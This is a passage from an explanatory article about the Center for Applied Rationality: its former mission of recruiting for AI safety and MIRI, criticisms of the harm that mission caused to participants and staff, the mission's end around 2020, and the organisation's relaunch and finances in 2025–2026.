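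There is strong evidence that guests knew these workshops were for recruiting, but it does not settle Sabien's claim, which was about the private aims of certain staff towards certain people at any of CFAR's programmes. Guests could also know that a workshop recruited for MIRI without knowing that an instructor was hiding her doubts to make MIRI look better, as Salamon had said she did.

Salamon said that she had harmed people by trying to talk to parts of their minds that could not cope with outside pressure. Most of them were not guests at mainline workshops. She wrote that many of them had an intense need to matter to AI safety, and that some felt their lives would be worthless unless they kept working at CFAR or MIRI. This is her most direct statement that the mission contributed to personal harm, though she thought such people might have struggled without her too.

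Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had come to MIRI after its 2015 summer programme, made a different criticism in the same thread. He was not sure how far he agreed with Sabien. He thought CFAR's events had often been very helpful, including to him, but had also fairly often damaged people's thinking because CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, did not sufficiently treat newcomers as people who could shape the group's aims. Newcomers would therefore learn the community's plan and look for a place in it, when they might have changed it. He thought CFAR had tried several fixes without addressing the underlying problem.

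Salamon largely agreed with this criticism, and said it was more or less why restarting the workshops had taken five years. Unlike Sabien's charge, it does not depend on anyone's secret intentions. It also closely fits the 2016 decision, because an organisation with an official cause has already decided what matters most before a newcomer arrives.

### Harm with other causes

Some of CFAR's problems had little to do with AI. Open Philanthropy had found CFAR's management and operations weak before the decision. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon compared the instructors who worked there between 2013 and 2020 to a travelling band, because they were often exhausted and had to keep performing emotionally intense work together. Many staff worked more than 60 hours a week, and some used CFAR's techniques to push colleagues to work harder. Urgency about AI probably made people more willing to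 accept these conditions, but better management could have limited them whatever CFAR's mission was.

CFAR may have lost a good deal of trust over the Brent Dill affair, the controversy over how the alumni council had handled allegations against a member of the community. But that was a different kind of failure, so the lost trust is not evidence against recruiting for AI safety. Salamon also does not cite the November 2019 protest at an alumni reunion as a reason for changing the mission.

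Salamon also answered a reader who was alarmed that rationality workshops might cause psychosis. About 1,800 people had attended CFAR's longer events, and she knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during or soon after one. One case was from CFAR's early years. The other, in about 2018, seemed to start when the guest took cannabis supplied by another participant. As she described them, neither case involved AI. She also knew of one episode in someone who had accepted a place but not yet attended. These numbers are too small to show whether the workshops raised the risk, and she could know only of episodes people told her about.

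The focus may also have harmed AI safety. One person wrote in the 2025 thread that a CFAR workshop ten years earlier had finally got them to study how to make AI more capable, which they now thought was bad. Nobody has tried to count such people, but if there were many, they would have to be weighed against the researchers CFAR brought into AI safety.

### How the mission ended

CFAR never announced the end of its AI safety mission as plainly as it had announced the beginning. The pandemic stopped its workshops in early 2020. The staff called the following period a sabbatical and said they had already planned to spend a couple of months of that year on study.

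The workshops for computer scientists did not resume once vaccines were available. Salamon said in 2021 that this was mainly because MIRI had discontinued the research programmes it was hiring for, rather than because of the pandemic. MIRI had paid the workshops' direct costs and lent some of its researchers because it needed to hire for those programmes. At the time, Salamon was still interested in running something similar with other partners.

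Salamon's own views had begun to change in 2020, during what she called "something of an existential crisis". She came to think that her ways of getting large numbers of people to agree, both at CFAR and while recruiting for MIRI, were useless in predictable respects. CFAR writes on its website that after about 60 workshops, "we declared narrative bankruptcy". It seems to have meant that it could no longer stand behind the story it had told about itself. Salamon later wrote that she had worked to dismantle the parts of CFAR's good reputation that she thought it had not earned.

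CFAR remained somewhat active in these years. In 2022 Salamon was involved in two small experimental workshops meant to keep participants' attention on the outside world instead of on their own minds. That autumn CFAR ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic. In June 2025 it offered an "experimental mini-workshop" in Berkeley, and three months later it announced its return.

### "A Center for Applied Rationality"

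The relaunched organisation asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", because it no longer wanted to seem like the one official center for the subject. Several readers found this ungrammatical, and CFAR soon told people to use "the" whenever "a" was awkward.

One reader asked whether the new workshops would serve any values apart from AI safety, and whether CFAR would protect those values if AI came to seem more urgent. By December 2025, AI safety was no longer CFAR's aim. Salamon, its executive director, wrote in *What's going on at CFAR?* that CFAR was not planning its work around achieving a better outcome for AI, recruiting people to AI safety, or persuading them to support better AI policies. She described her own motives as "complicated" and still partly related to AI safety.

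That resembles the position before 2016, when a director with strong views on AI ran a school without an official cause. The main difference is that she has now told everyone her views. She does not promise to keep to CFAR's principles, but she plans to review them every three months and to say publicly if she changes her mind. Everyone who teaches or develops classes now works very part-time, partly so that they depend less on CFAR for income and a sense of purpose and can more easily admit that something is wrong.

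CFAR describes the new workshops as a convention for people whose hobby is rationality. The workshops keep the old format and roughly two-thirds of the old material. The rest covers topics such as pride in craftsmanship, where people find the energy for hard work, and how to use a technique without overriding one's own judgement. Salamon wants guests to adopt a habit because it makes sense to them, not because an instructor is impressive or because it might help with AI risk in the long run.

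She was relieved to see none of the old problems with power and authority at the first full workshop, held in California in November 2025. In the most popular activity, which lasted three and a half hours, guests took turns of about ten minutes to work on a problem of their choice while a partner helped as directed. In earlier years, similar activities had left many people feeling hurried or attacked. Her account is encouraging, but it is an organiser's impression of a single event, and disguised pressure is hard for an organiser to see.

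Participants pay between $2,000 and $5,000, depending on their age and income, compared with $3,900 before 2020. The fees do not cover the costs. The November workshop lost about $28,400, and CFAR expected to lose about $130,600 on the four it hoped to run in 2026. Salamon wrote that a large majority of donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. CFAR no longer appeals to donors on that basis and has yet to show that it can cover its costs without doing so.

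In 2025 CFAR received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor. Its winter fundraiser, which had a basic target of $125,000 and a higher target of $200,000, fell short. CFAR also rents out its house in Bodega Bay, which it could sell in an emergency to fund a few more years of operation. Salamon has said that if the new approach cannot support itself financially, she will close CFAR rather than return to the old one.

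The second workshop took place near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. On 16 June, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced the next one, for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. That made two workshops for the year, half the number planned. In the announcement, CFAR (2026) promised classic rationality classes and ideas from other philosophical traditions but did not mention AI.
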